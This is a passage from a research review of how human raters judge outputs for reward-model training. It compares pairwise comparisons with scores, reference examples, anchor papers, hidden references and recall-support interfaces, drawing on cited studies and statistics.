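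Kreutzer and colleagues then removed each rater's offset and stretch from the scores, which raised inter-rater alpha from 0.23 to 0.28. A correction made after the scores are collected can therefore give them part of the benefit of comparisons, although it does not remove drift. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) later reported higher agreement for scores than for comparisons, 0.51 against 0.39. Those figures come from the same experiment after filtering, which kept only 8 of the 16 people who gave scores and 5 of the 14 who made comparisons, so they reflect the most consistent raters rather than ordinary use of either format.

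A study of Chinese paintings found a clearer advantage for comparisons. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts, five for each type of painting, judge 150 works in both formats. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement between rankings to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.80 for comparisons and 0.70 for scores. A ranking built from comparisons draws on about 24 judgements of each painting, so some of this gap could come from averaging. But when the researchers converted the scores into choices between the same pairs, all five experts agreed on 29% of pairs, against 42% for direct comparisons. The experts always gave scores first and made comparisons at least two days later, so familiarity with the paintings may also have made the comparisons more consistent.

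Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, also found that people agreed more when comparing how well captions matched images than when scoring it, but they had only eight raters. These results make it plausible that people judging AI outputs would also agree more on comparisons than on scores, especially where the criteria are vague. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the advantage of comparisons was larger for overall quality and artistic conception than for colour.

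Comparisons still reflect some of raters' personal habits. The experts in the painting study called between 0% and 26% of their pairs a tie, and those who recorded more ties agreed less with the group. Comparisons can also contradict one another, as when a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Depending on the expert, this happened in 0.1% to 4.5% of sets of three. The position of an output can matter too. Raters in Wang and colleagues' project preferred the second response in 42% of pairs and the first in 37%, but they scored the second higher about as often as they preferred it, so it may have been better.

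Comparing every pair becomes impractical as the number of items grows. A set of n items has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 1,225 for 50 paintings. *DISRQAD* (2026), a dataset of image quality ratings, used comparisons only in a pilot to choose a scoring method, because the number of pairs would have grown too fast. Zhao and colleagues used half the possible pairs, and the comparisons still took their experts about 108 hours, while the scores took 7. This is less of a problem when a reward model learns from only two answers per prompt, because the rater makes one comparison instead of giving two scores.

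### When scores do as well or better

Comparisons are worth using if the reduction in error outweighs the information they lose. Shah and colleagues analysed this trade-off mathematically, and *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) developed the analysis further. If all items are judged equally often, the better format depends on how much error each format has and how widely the items differ in quality. Given enough judgements, it doesn't depend on the number of items or judgements.

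The theory does not settle most realistic cases, however. Under the 2014 bounds, comparisons are certain to be more accurate only if the error variance of scores is at least 80 times that of comparisons, and the threshold rises as the items differ more. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend a small trial of both formats on items with known answers. In their data, estimates of city distances from five workers' comparisons had about half the squared error of estimates from scores (0.17 against 0.33). For spelling mistakes, where the error rates were closer, scores had slightly less error (0.35 against 0.36), although comparisons still ranked the items more accurately.

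In the translation experiment, the reward model trained on scores was also better. Its predictions correlated at 0.22 with a standard measure of translation quality, against 0.13 for the model trained on comparisons. Kreutzer and colleagues found a similar gap (0.26 against 0.13) when they replaced the human judgements with computed ones, so rater inconsistency doesn't explain it. The extra detail in a score may have mattered more because there were so few translations. This explanation fits the study by Wang and colleagues, which had about 6,800 training pairs, recorded the strength of preference, and found that the formats nearly tied.

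White, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly for scores in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained simulated robots on human judgements of clips lasting one to two seconds. Twenty people completed two 30-minute sessions in random order, one rating single clips as good or bad and the other comparing pairs. On the two tasks with a measurable goal, robots trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. Participants found comparisons more demanding and discouraging, although they liked the two formats equally.

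To learn from these ratings, the reward model first predicts a total reward for each clip, which the method rescales to between 0 and 1. The method then sets boundaries between the rating classes so that each class contains as many clips as the rater put there. If a strict rater calls 70% of clips bad, the boundary sits above the lowest 70% of predicted rewards. The probability that a clip with rescaled reward R belongs to class i is proportional to:

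exp(−k × (R − lower boundary of i) × (R − upper boundary of i))

The probability is highest when R lies midway between the two boundaries, and k reflects how noisy the rater's labels are. Because the boundaries adapt to the rater, a constant offset in the ratings does little harm, but drift is still harmful because one set of boundaries must fit both the early and the late ratings. White and colleagues call inconsistency from fatigue or inattention an open problem, and they did not test whether people would give the same ratings a second time.

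Participants gave about 14 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute. A single rating was quicker than a comparison, but rating two clips took 8.6 seconds, while comparing them took 6.9. Comparisons were slowest when the clips looked alike. The translation raters also struggled with similar pairs, but they still found comparisons slightly easier than ratings overall (5.7 against 4.8, where 10 meant very easy). White and colleagues' participants felt differently, perhaps because choosing between "good" and "bad" is simpler than choosing among five grades. For long chatbot answers, reading time probably matters more than the choice itself.

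### When scores and comparisons conflict

The two formats can also favour different answers. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected scores from 1 to 7 and separate comparisons for the same AI responses, and report that the formats disagree about 60% of the time. Most of the disagreement among human raters involves ties:

| Result for 500 pairs judged by people | Share |
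|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% |
| Tie in both | 13.3% |
| Tie in scores only | 27.5% |
| Tie in comparisons only | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Ordinary inconsistency could explain much of the disagreement between scores and comparisons. Bansal and colleagues measured agreement between people by giving half credit when only one side recorded a tie. By that measure, scores and comparisons agreed 63% of the time, almost exactly as often as one person's comparisons agreed with the majority of three others. The conflicting pairs were also closer in quality. Some raters' explanations of their choices suggest that the format changed what they paid attention to, but these are individual cases.

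The conflict can still affect which AI system appears better. Bansal and colleagues had reward models pick the best of 64 answers, then asked people to judge the results. When people made comparisons, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people gave scores, the gains were about 4 points for the comparison-trained model and 5 for the score-trained one. Both reward models had learned from an AI's judgements rather than people's, but the result shows that a reward model can appear better when the test uses the same format as its training.

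Conflicts are rarer when raters score the two answers together. Wang and colleagues showed raters both answers, asked for scores and then asked for a preference. The difference in helpfulness scores correlated with the preference at 0.90. Raters may have made their preferences fit the scores they had just given, but seeing both answers at once would also have helped them apply one standard. Comparisons still added detail, since 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores had a clear winner.

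### Scoring several items together

A rating interface can show items side by side and still ask for scores. Sakaguchi and Van Durme (2018), in *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support*, built such a hybrid, called EASL (Efficient Annotation of Scalar Labels). It represents what is known about each item as a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Both start at 1, which makes every score equally likely. EASL then repeats these steps:

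1. It selects the fifth of the items with the most uncertain scores, as measured by the variance of their curves.
2. It adds four companions to each of these items. It draws them at random but favours items with similar estimated scores, because comparing a very good item with a very bad one reveals little.
3. A rater sees the five items on one screen and scores each from 0 to 100.
4. EASL divides each score by 100 to get s, then adds s to α and 1 − s to β.
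5. It takes the peak of the new curve, (α − 1)/(α + β − 2), as the item's estimated score.

The chance of choosing item j as a companion for item i is proportional to their match quality:

match quality = √(2γ²/c²) × exp(−(Mᵢ − Mⱼ)² / 2c²), where c² = 2γ² + σᵢ² + σⱼ²

Here M is an item's estimated score, σ² is its variance, and γ is a constant that the researchers set to 0.1. Match quality falls as the estimated scores move apart, but it falls more slowly when the estimates are still uncertain.

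Suppose an item receives an 80 and then a 60. After the first score, α is 1.8, β is 1.2 and the estimate is 0.8. After the second, α is 2.4, β is 1.6 and the estimate is 0.7. The estimate is always the average of the scores so far, so any gain in accuracy must come from which items EASL selects and how it displays them. The variance falls from 0.083 at the start to 0.060 and then 0.048. Scores of 100 and 40 would also leave it at 0.048, so EASL doesn't give extra attention to items that raters disagree on.

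Sakaguchi and Van Durme first tested EASL by asking online workers how common 150 verbs are. With EASL, about two ratings per verb produced a ranking about as accurate as three ratings per verb when verbs were shown one at a time. For political statements, four EASL ratings matched six one-at-a-time ratings. EASL also needed fewer ratings to rank machine translation systems. In that test, the closest to AI training, workers scored five translations of the same sentence. The researchers estimate that a project could label 50% more items for the same money, but they paid per item and did not compare how long the two methods took.

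The gain after only two rounds probably comes more from the shared screen than from the selection of items, because EASL has little data on the items at that stage. The experiments did not test the two features separately, and nobody rated the same items again later. In theory, offset and drift affect all five items on a screen equally, so they cancel out of the differences between items, as they do in a comparison. But EASL averages the raw scores, so a strict rater still lowers the scores of all five. RankME, a related method from the same year, also has raters score several outputs together.

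Because EASL used scores, it placed extreme statements closer to their reference values than pure ranking did. On a scale from 0 (very conservative) to 100 (very liberal), "democrats are corrupt" had a reference score of 0. EASL put it at 7 and the ranking method put it at 30. "The republicans are useless" had a reference score of 100, and EASL put it at 92 and the ranking method at 76. The ranking method used only the distances between statements, not their distance from the ends of the scale, so it could not have detected that every statement was liberal if that had been the case.

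Zhao and colleagues combined the formats differently. They used comparisons to order the paintings, then fixed the scale with paintings whose scores the experts largely agreed on. Two ranking methods gave final scores that differed by 0.16 points on average with these fixed points and 0.28 without them.

### Scale points, labels and sliders

A scale with few points forces raters to round. Rounding to steps of width w adds a variance of about w²/12. If a rater's random error has a standard deviation of half a point, a five-point scale adds about 33% to the error variance. Half-point steps add only 8%, and a 100-point slider over the same range adds less than 0.1%. Finer scales therefore help little once the steps are smaller than the rater's error.

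Too many options may also make rating harder. In White and colleagues' study, one researcher trained a simulated robot three times with each number of rating classes from two to eight. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. White and colleagues suggest that raters struggle to give each class a distinct meaning when there are too many. In simulations without human raters, however, more classes helped on one task and hurt on another, so the results don't establish a single best number.

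Labels and descriptions don't ensure that people use a scale the same way. Zhao and colleagues gave their experts a written description of each of the five levels, but the experts' average scores still ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. The share of scores at the extremes, 1 or 5, ranged from 10% to 81%.

Sliders let raters record smaller differences, but Sakaguchi and Van Durme note that people may have no settled sense of what a number between 0 and 100 means for a new task. Agreement between individual raters was low on both the slider used by Broukhim and colleagues and the five-point labelled scale used by Kreutzer and colleagues. The two studies used different tasks and statistics, so their results cannot show which format is better. To compare the formats, the same raters would need to score the same outputs in both, with repeated ratings in each.

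## Do fixed reference examples make raters agree?

A label such as "good" leaves each rater to decide how good an answer must be to earn it. A reference example narrows that choice by showing every rater the same answer and its fixed score. Raters can then ask whether a new answer is better or worse than the one marked 5, which gives their scores some of the consistency of direct comparisons.

### How a shared example aligns scores

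Suppose two examples carry scores of 3 and 6. A strict rater privately feels that they deserve 2 and 5, and a more lenient rater feels that they deserve 3 and 7. Both then read a new answer that lies halfway between the examples. Without the examples, the strict rater would give it 3.5 and the lenient one 5. With them, both can place it halfway and give it 4.5. If x is a rater's private impression of the new answer, and L and H are the same rater's impressions of the lower and higher example, the score is:

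score = 3 + (6 − 3) × (x − L) / (H − L)

A constant offset drops out of both differences, and a stretch factor cancels because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally. Drift also cancels if raters look at the examples again as they work. A single example can remove the offset but not the stretch factor, because it fixes only one point on the scale. Random error remains, and a rater who misjudges an example carries that mistake into every score based on it.

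Fixed examples can make raters agree even when the examples' own scores are wrong. Suppose one example is correctly marked 3 and another is marked 6 but deserves a 5. Raters will place an answer that deserves a 4 halfway between them, so they will all give it 4.5, which is half a point too high. Seeing an example's score may also bias raters towards that number, as seeing a predicted score might. Raters may also reward answers for resembling the high-scoring example in length or wording.

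### Scoring generated text against a reference

In *RankME*, Novikova and colleagues (2018) tested reference examples on computer-generated text. Three crowdworkers rated each output, with 100 outputs from each of three systems that turn structured data into sentences. The study compared three rating methods. The first was a six-point scale without a reference. The second was magnitude estimation, in which raters see a reference sentence with a preset number, such as 100, and give 200 to an output that seems twice as good or 50 to one that seems half as good. The third, RankME, uses the same kind of reference, but raters also rank all the outputs relative to one another.

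Workers judged whether each output was natural, whether it was informative (gave all the useful facts in the data) and how good it was overall. In one version they answered all three questions in a single task, and in the other each question was a separate task. The table shows the ICC between workers:

| Criterion | Questions asked | Six-point scale | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
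| Naturalness | Separately | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Quality | Separately | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness | Separately | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Naturalness | Together | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| Quality | Together | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Informativeness | Together | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.72 |

Agreement clearly improved only when workers judged naturalness and quality separately. When they answered all the questions together, agreement on both stayed low with every method. The highest agreement, 0.93, was for informativeness on the plain six-point scale. Workers could check informativeness against the data they were shown, so they already had a shared standard and a reference sentence added little.

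The reference explains only part of the gains in agreement. Moving from the six-point scale to magnitude estimation added a reference but also replaced six fixed options with an open-ended scale. The finer scale was probably the smaller factor. If the six-point scores had a standard deviation of one point, removing the rounding would have raised an ICC of 0.41 only to about 0.45. RankME kept the reference and added ranking, which accounts for half of the total gain for naturalness ratings and about 30% of the gain for quality ratings.

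Workers may also have agreed on quality by judging only part of what the question covered, which would make their ratings less valid. They were supposed to consider grammar and fluency as well as content. Yet when they judged each criterion separately with RankME, their quality scores correlated at 0.74 with informativeness and −0.04 with naturalness. Workers saw the source data when they judged quality, so they may have agreed largely because they were all checking facts. Alternatively, the sentences may have differed too little in fluency to affect the quality scores.

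Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, isolated the reference by showing it to only some raters. They asked 77 crowdworkers to score chatbot replies to 50 online conversations. About half of the workers saw a standard reply marked 100, and the rest saw neither the reply nor the number. The ICC rose in three of four cases:

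| Criterion | Questions per screen | No reference | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | Two | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Coherence | Two | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Readability | One | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Coherence | One | 0.15 | 0.73 |

The reference also moved scores towards 100. The average rose from 59 to 73 with two questions per screen and from 61 to 69 with one. Santhanam and colleagues suspect that anchoring caused the higher agreement. But moving every score the same proportion of the way to 100 would not raise the ICC by itself, because the differences between items and between raters would shrink equally. Another possible explanation is that workers could enter any number, and those without a reference could not tell whether 50 was a good score. A reference may help less on a scale with fixed ends and labels.

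More worryingly, workers may have rewarded replies for resembling the reference reply. That would raise agreement while penalising good replies that took the conversation in a different direction. The study had no outside measure of quality that could reveal this. The reference also added 11 minutes to an average session of 55 minutes when each screen had two questions, and 4 minutes to an average session of 51 minutes when each had one.

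### Anchor papers in essay marking

Examiners have long marked essays against examples called anchor papers or benchmarks. In *Benchmark rating procedure, best of both worlds?* (2023), Bouwer, Koster and van den Bergh had 36 untrained university students mark letters by primary-school pupils. Some gave an overall mark from 1 to 10, and some used a checklist of 15 features. The others compared each letter with five benchmark letters scored from 70 to 130, each with a short explanation of its score.

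Differences in severity between raters made up 35% of the variance in overall marks without benchmarks, but only 8% with them. Yet a single rater's reliability did not improve significantly. It was 0.64 with benchmarks and 0.48 without them for one writing task, but 0.48 with and 0.60 without for the other. This measure of reliability ignores consistent differences in severity, so it need not improve when those differences shrink. The published variance shares imply that benchmarks raised one rater's absolute-agreement intraclass correlation (ICC), which counts differences in severity, from about 0.35 to 0.54. The consistency ICC, which ignores them, rose only from 0.56 to 0.59. The benchmarks made raters more alike in severity but did little to help them judge which of two letters was better.

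In AI training, this alignment matters mainly when raters split the answers between them. The checklist achieved it without examples, also reducing the severity differences to 8%, but with it, pupils' scores depended more on which task they had written about.

Benchmarks also work less well for texts that differ from them. In a second experiment, ten raters used persuasive letters as benchmarks. Agreement held up for persuasive letters on another topic but fell for letters of advice. With one set of benchmarks, the reliability of five raters' average fell from 0.92 for persuasive letters on a new topic to 0.84 for the letters of advice. For a single rater, this corresponds to a fall from about 0.70 to 0.51. Raters always marked the letters of advice last, so fatigue may have contributed. Prompts to a chatbot vary far more than these letters did, so a project that covers computer code, poems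 and medical questions would probably need separate examples for each.

In a later experiment, Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing*, had two raters mark 183 pupils' essays against five benchmarks, while two groups of six compared the essays in pairs. The benchmark raters agreed closely, with a single-rater ICC of 0.84. This does not show that the benchmarks aligned them, because the researchers rescaled each rater's scores to remove differences in severity before measuring agreement, and no comparison group scored the essays without benchmarks.

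The benchmark essays were labelled 70, 85, 100, 115 and 130. On the same scale, pairwise comparisons put them at 74, 94, 98, 111 and 121, so the essays labelled 85 and 100 were only 4 points apart instead of 15. Raters who trusted the labels would all exaggerate the differences between essays in that part of the scale. Scores given with benchmarks also clustered more tightly around the middle, so they separated good essays from very good ones less clearly than comparisons did.

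None of these experiments on text had people score the same items again later, so they show how examples affect agreement between raters but not how they affect a rater's consistency over time. A rater's own earlier items could also serve as examples, but they would not align that rater's scores with anyone else's.

### Reference sounds in listening tests

Audio engineers use references to check raters as well as to align them. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) describes a standard test called MUSHRA (Multi Stimulus test with Hidden Reference and Anchor) in *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015). Listeners hear an original recording, then score several processed versions of it from 0 to 100, along with an unmarked copy of the original and two deliberately damaged versions, called anchors. One anchor lacks the frequencies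 above 3.5 kHz, and the other lacks those above 7 kHz.

The designers know that the hidden copy should score highest, so they can spot unreliable listeners. The ITU excludes anyone who scores the hidden copy below 90 on more than 15% of items, or the 7 kHz anchor above 90 on more than 15%. If more than a quarter of listeners score that anchor above 90 on an item, the item is probably at fault, and the rule does not apply to it. Agreement in the final data therefore partly reflects the removal of unreliable listeners. Designers of AI rating tasks could build similar checks by deleting a necessary step from a good answer or inserting a false statement. They would know which version is better without deciding what score either deserves.

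A reference can distort scores once the systems being tested are as good as the reference. *Rethinking MUSHRA* (2024) reports that listeners marked down modern synthetic speech for failing to match a human recording labelled as the reference. When the researchers repeated the test without telling listeners which recording was the reference, the best Tamil system scored much closer to the human recording, whose own score fell. The gap also narrowed in Hindi, though by less. Direct comparisons had also suggested that the systems were close to human speech. A question to a chatbot can have many good answers, so showing raters a reference answer marked 100 could similarly lead them to treat every difference from it as a fault.

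Hidden references avoid this problem. They cannot guide raters, but they let the developer estimate each rater's offset and subtract it afterwards. *Speech MOS multi-task learning and rater bias correction* (2022) describes a method that needs no reference at all:

rater's offset = average of (rater's score − average score from the other raters of the same item)

A second version fits a straight line, so it can also correct the stretch factor. Such corrections cannot anchor raters and take none of their time. But they don't correct drift, and they treat the panel's average as the standard even if the whole panel is too lenient.

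### How the range of quality shifts scores

Raters tend to use the whole scale, whatever the quality of the items they rate. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, measured this with recordings from 187 sources, mostly speech synthesis systems, which listeners had already scored from 1 to 5 in one large test. New listeners heard recordings from only the best 93, 46, 23 or 11 sources. In the smallest group, the lowest-ranked system scored 1.28 points below its original average. Many listeners gave a score of 1, which no recording in this group had received in the original test. They still gave high scores more often than low ones, so they kept some sense of an absolute standard.

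A narrow range also makes small differences easier to detect. Of the 55 possible pairs among the top 11, the original test found a statistically significant difference in 2, and the new test found one in 25.

Cooper and Yamagishi varied the items that people rated, not a set of reference examples. But they cite an earlier experiment in which MUSHRA scores changed with the mix of good and bad recordings even though the anchors stayed the same. Fixed examples therefore do not fully prevent the other items from influencing scores. In AI training, the same answer may score lower in a batch from a strong model than in a batch from a weak one, and a reward model trained on both batches would learn a difference that does not exist.

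The choice of examples can shift scores too. Osborn Popp, Ryan and Thompson (2009), in *The critical role of anchor paper selection in writing assessment*, had two groups of raters mark the same essays with the same written criteria. One group's anchor papers came from the pupils' own school grade and the other's from three grades. The groups' scores differed in level, and the groups also ranked the essays differently. A developer could correct the difference in level by adding a constant to one group's scores, but this would not change the ranking. The researchers attribute the difference in scores to the anchor papers, not to one group being stricter overall.

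### Examples that people imitate

People may also copy features of an example that its designers never meant to recommend. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 datasets for which crowdworkers wrote questions after seeing examples. On average, 73% of the examples followed one dominant pattern, such as starting with "How long", and so did about 61% of the workers' questions.

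To test whether the pattern simply suited the task, the researchers asked ten graduate students to write questions with and without examples. For questions about the duration of events, "how long" appeared in 68% of those written with examples and 38% of those written without. For a second task, "What is the name" appeared in 32% and 8%, respectively. Providing many examples did not always prevent the effect. In five of the datasets, all with relatively many examples, the pattern was more common in the workers' questions than in the examples.

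This result applies most directly to people who write example answers for an AI to learn from. Raters only judge answers, so the effect on them may be weaker. But if every high-scoring example is long and uses bullet points, raters could reasonably conclude that length and bullet points raise the score. They would then agree more, and the reward model would learn to favour that format.

### Choosing and replacing examples

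Pairwise comparisons are a good way to choose examples. In the two-stage method that Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues recommend, raters first compare outputs from a pilot batch to establish how the outputs rank and how far apart they are. Designers then pick examples from across the range, and raters score all later outputs against these. The best examples are outputs that the pilot raters agreed on, because an example with a disputed score cannot serve as a fixed reference.

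Two examples are enough in theory, but more can help if raters use the scale unevenly, for instance by making fine distinctions among poor answers but few among good ones. Both essay studies used five examples and did not test other numbers. Bouwer, Koster and van den Bergh suggest that teachers start with one average example and add others gradually, since markers have to agree on the quality of each. More examples also take longer to read. At 250 words a minute, a rater would need about eight minutes to read five 400-word chatbot answers before scoring anything.

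Parmar and colleagues recommend giving each worker a different random sample of examples from a varied pool, so that workers don't imitate the same few. This suits people who write answers, but raters who see different examples may adopt different standards. Designers of rating tasks could instead show everyone the same set, with two examples at each score that differ in length, tone and approach.

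Examples can also be placed beside the answer options. In *STRIDE*, Ni, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked people how pedestrians would move in various scenes. In a 12-person pilot, participants struggled to choose between numerical ranges, even with reference information such as normal walking speed. People finished faster after the researchers added pictures to most of the options, but the researchers also added illustrations to the scenes at the same time, and there was no control group. In the main study, raters agreed most on direction and spatial layout, which the interface showed as pictures, but those questions may have been easier. For text, the equivalent would be a short sample answer next to each point on the scale.

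Examples go out of date as models improve. The ITU warns that a listening test may be invalid if most systems score between 80 and 100, and advises that anchors resemble the faults under test. By the same logic, AI developers should replace their examples when most outputs beat the best one, or when the low-scoring ones contain mistakes that current models no longer make. High-quality examples that are close in quality would then help raters tell strong answers apart.

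Replacing the examples changes what each score means, so raters should score one batch of answers with both the old and the new set. If the batch averages 5.2 with the old examples and 4.6 with the new ones, the developer can add 0.6 to later scores to make them comparable with earlier ones. This correction is not enough if the two sets also lead raters to rank the answers differently. In that case, the developer should have raters rescore the older training answers, or train the reward model only on score differences between answers rated with the same examples.

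## Do raters score more steadily when they can see what they scored before?

Most rating interfaces remove an item from the screen once it has a score, so raters have to rely on memory to apply the same standard again. By the hundredth answer in a batch, a rater remembers only some of the earlier ones. Recall support is any part of an interface that shows raters their earlier judgements. It usually consists of exemplars, which are items the same rater has already scored, shown with their scores beside the new item. Unlike reference examples, which set one standard for all raters, exemplars help each rater apply their own standard consistently.

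People compare new items with remembered ones even when nothing on the screen prompts them to. In *The Design Space of Opinion Measurement Interfaces* (2012), Nobarany, Oram and colleagues watched seven people rate items such as films, restaurants and recipes on ordinary review sites. All seven mentioned similar items or earlier experiences when they explained their ratings. One gave a film a 6 because it fell between two she had just rated 5 and 8, closer to the 5. Another seemed to have clear criteria for each number of stars, but changed his rating of one film after rating the next. Comparison seemed unimportant only for music.

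Nobarany and colleagues use a model from social psychology to explain where a display of previously scored answers could help. In the model, a person forms an automatic impression, retrieves relevant information from memory, and then turns the resulting opinion into a point on the scale. The display replaces part of the retrieval from memory. A rater who remembers an answer they scored 5 yesterday as better than it was will score today's answers too low, and seeing that answer again could correct this drift.

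### Rating, ranking and recall

Nobarany and colleagues classify interfaces along two dimensions. One is the measurement scale, which is either absolute (rating each item) or relative (ranking items against one another). The other is recall support, measured by how many earlier items the person can see. They built four interfaces for judging films:

| Interface | Task | Earlier films shown |
|---|---|---|
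| Stars | Rate from 1 to 10 | None |
| Stars+History | Rate from 1 to 10 | One for each star level |
| Binary | Choose the better of two films, several times | One at a time, about log₂ k in total |
| List | Drag the film to its place in a ranked list | All k, a few at a time |

Here k is the number of films the person has already judged. A ranking interface has to show at least one earlier film for the person to compare with the new one. Comparing only Stars and Binary would therefore mix the effect of recall support with the effect of ranking. Stars+History separates them because it differs from Stars only in the films it displays.

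In an early version of Stars+History, the last film the user had rated at each level appeared only when they moved the pointer over that star. Some people went back and forth over the stars several times before deciding, so the researchers made the films always visible.

In Binary, the user compares the new film with the one in the middle of the ranking, then with the middle film of whichever half the new film belongs in, and so on until only one position remains. The twentieth film needs at most five comparisons. Ranking all 20 takes at most 69, while comparing every pair would take 190.

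List lets the user place a film directly in a ranking. Coloured bands divide the ranking into films the user liked, disliked or felt neutral about. The researchers showed only a small part of the list at once because they wanted the design to work with hundreds of films.

### How people used the four interfaces

Sixteen volunteers each named 20 films they had watched in the previous three years. They judged all 20 in each of four sessions, switching between interfaces so that they ended up judging every film once with each interface. The sessions were at least 12 hours apart, and 29 hours on average. Participants also did a memory exercise meant to make their earlier judgements harder to remember. They watched a series of film pictures and had to notice when one matched the picture two steps before.

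Stars and Stars+History were both significantly faster than the two ranking interfaces, in both logged times and participants' own impressions. The films displayed in Stars+History did not noticeably slow participants down. Seven participants thought Stars+History was faster than Stars, and only one thought it was slower. The clock started after participants had seen the film's name and picture and clicked a button, so the measured time left out most of the time spent remembering the film.

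To assess accuracy, the researchers showed participants summaries of their judgements from each interface and asked which best represented their taste. Nine of the 16 put Stars+History first. It ranked significantly higher than Binary, but the format of the summaries may explain some of that gap, because Binary's ranked list didn't separate the films a person liked from the rest. The comparison with Stars is fairer because both summaries had the same format, and the advantage of Stars+History there was not significant.

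The researchers expected recall support to reduce mental effort, but found no significant difference between the interfaces. Eight participants found Stars+History less demanding than Stars, four found it more demanding and four saw no difference. Some said the display made them try harder, and one said, "now that I see the history I do care". Nobarany and colleagues suggest that this extra effort hid any reduction in the effort of remembering earlier scores. If so, recall support might improve paid rating work partly by making raters more careful, though raters who earn a fixed amount per item have a reason to ignore it.

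Ten participants preferred Stars+History overall, three Binary, two List and one Stars. Stars+History was significantly more popular than each of the others, but participants' rankings of the four interfaces agreed only weakly (Kendall's W = 0.26). An option to hide the rating history would suit people who prefer to judge each item separately, but it would also make the effect of the history harder to measure.

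More recall support was not always better. List showed every earlier film, but three people used it only to sort films into the three bands, and three others found it hard to drag a film to the right place. With Binary, people struggled to choose between films that seemed too different to compare; as one participant complained, "One is funny, one has a great story". People sometimes chose arbitrarily, and one arbitrary choice can put a film in the wrong half of the ranking. If each choice had a 10% chance of being wrong, all five choices for the twentieth film would be right 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A misplaced film then misdirects later searches, and users rarely notice the error because they see only one pair at a time.

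Chatbot answers can be just as hard to compare, since a rater may have no sensible way to rank a poem against a correction to computer code. The number of comparisons needed for each new answer also grows, though slowly, and the thousandth answer would need up to ten. Showing exemplars beside an ordinary rating scale avoids both problems, because raters can ignore an exemplar that doesn't help.

However, the experiment does not show whether recall support makes ratings steadier. Participants judged each film only once with each interface, so Nobarany and colleagues could not measure intra-rater consistency. They did find that people use recall support and like it, and that it adds little time. The ranking interfaces were less polished than the familiar stars, and the researchers gave more weight to participants' comments than to the numbers. Within each block of four films, Stars+History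 always came after Stars, so a little extra practice may have helped its results.

### Evidence from repeated ratings

The best direct evidence that exemplars improve consistency comes from *Rating support interfaces to improve user experience and recommender accuracy* (Nguyen et al., 2013), which tested two ways to help users with the difficult task of turning a preference into a number. One reminded users what an item was like by showing descriptive tags chosen for that user. The other showed exemplars, so that users could relate a new rating to an earlier one. Exemplars made users' ratings more consistent and improved the quality of the data.

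Nguyen's doctoral dissertation, *Enhancing User Experience With Recommender Systems Beyond Prediction Accuracies* (2016), also reports that exemplars improved consistency. Nguyen compared four interfaces, three of which added tags, exemplars or both. One design made comparison easier by placing the new film beside a similar one from the user's history, with a diagram of the tags they shared. Stars+History, by contrast, displays one film per star level, whether or not it resembles the new one, which shows how the person has used the whole scale. The dissertation and the 2013 paper probably describe the same experiment, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

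Repeated ratings let researchers estimate how much random error, or noise, a person's ratings contain. The difference between two ratings of the same film contains the random error of both, so the error in a single rating is:

s = standard deviation of the differences / √2

If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.7 stars, a single rating has an error of about 0.5 stars. This noise also limits how well any system can predict new ratings:

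(total prediction error)² = (system's own error)² + s²

Suppose a recommender's own error is 0.7 stars. With rating noise of 0.5 stars, its total error is 0.86. If a better interface cuts the noise to 0.3, the total falls to 0.76, although the recommender is no better. For the same reason, a reward model can appear to improve when the ratings used to test it become less noisy.

Lower prediction error doesn't prove that ratings have become more valid. If exemplars pull new ratings towards old ones, the new ratings become easier to predict from the old ones even if they describe the person's taste less well.

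Some interfaces show raters all their earlier scores. RankTrace, which Lopes, Yannakakis and Liapis introduced in 2017, lets players of a horror game turn a dial to record how tense each moment felt. The screen shows the line they have drawn so far, and the scale has no top or bottom, so players judge each moment against earlier ones. The slope of the line predicted the players' skin responses better than its height did. This supports treating such judgements as relative, but it does not show that seeing the line helped. To test that, researchers would have to compare RankTrace with a version that hides the earlier part of the line.

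### From films to chatbot answers

Films are unusually easy to recognise because a small picture can remind someone of one they saw last year. Nobarany and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to things that lack such an image. Chatbot answers lack one, and a rater who spent two minutes on an answer among hundreds of others will probably have forgotten it by the next day.

Recall support is more valuable for chatbot answers, because raters remember less without it, but it also takes more time. Rereading two 400-word answers would add more than three minutes to every new item. So the finding that recall support adds no time probably doesn't apply to chatbot answers unless raters can recognise an exemplar from something short. A 25-word note in which the rater explained the score, for example, takes about six seconds to read.

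The ratings also serve a different purpose. A film recommender predicts one person's taste, so a private standard does no harm as long as it stays the same. A reward model usually learns from many raters, so differences between their private standards matter. The recommender studies support the claim that exemplars make individuals more consistent, but they provide little evidence about whether exemplars make raters agree.

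Exemplars may be most useful on fine scales, because raters who can't say what a 62 means can often tell whether a new answer is better than one they scored 62. Nobarany and colleagues suggest that recall support could help people use precise scales, but they tested only a ten-point scale.

### Steady scores on an arbitrary scale

Showing raters their earlier scores could also preserve early mistakes. A rater's first few scores are partly guesses, and if they stay on the screen as examples, later scores may be consistent with them but still wrong.

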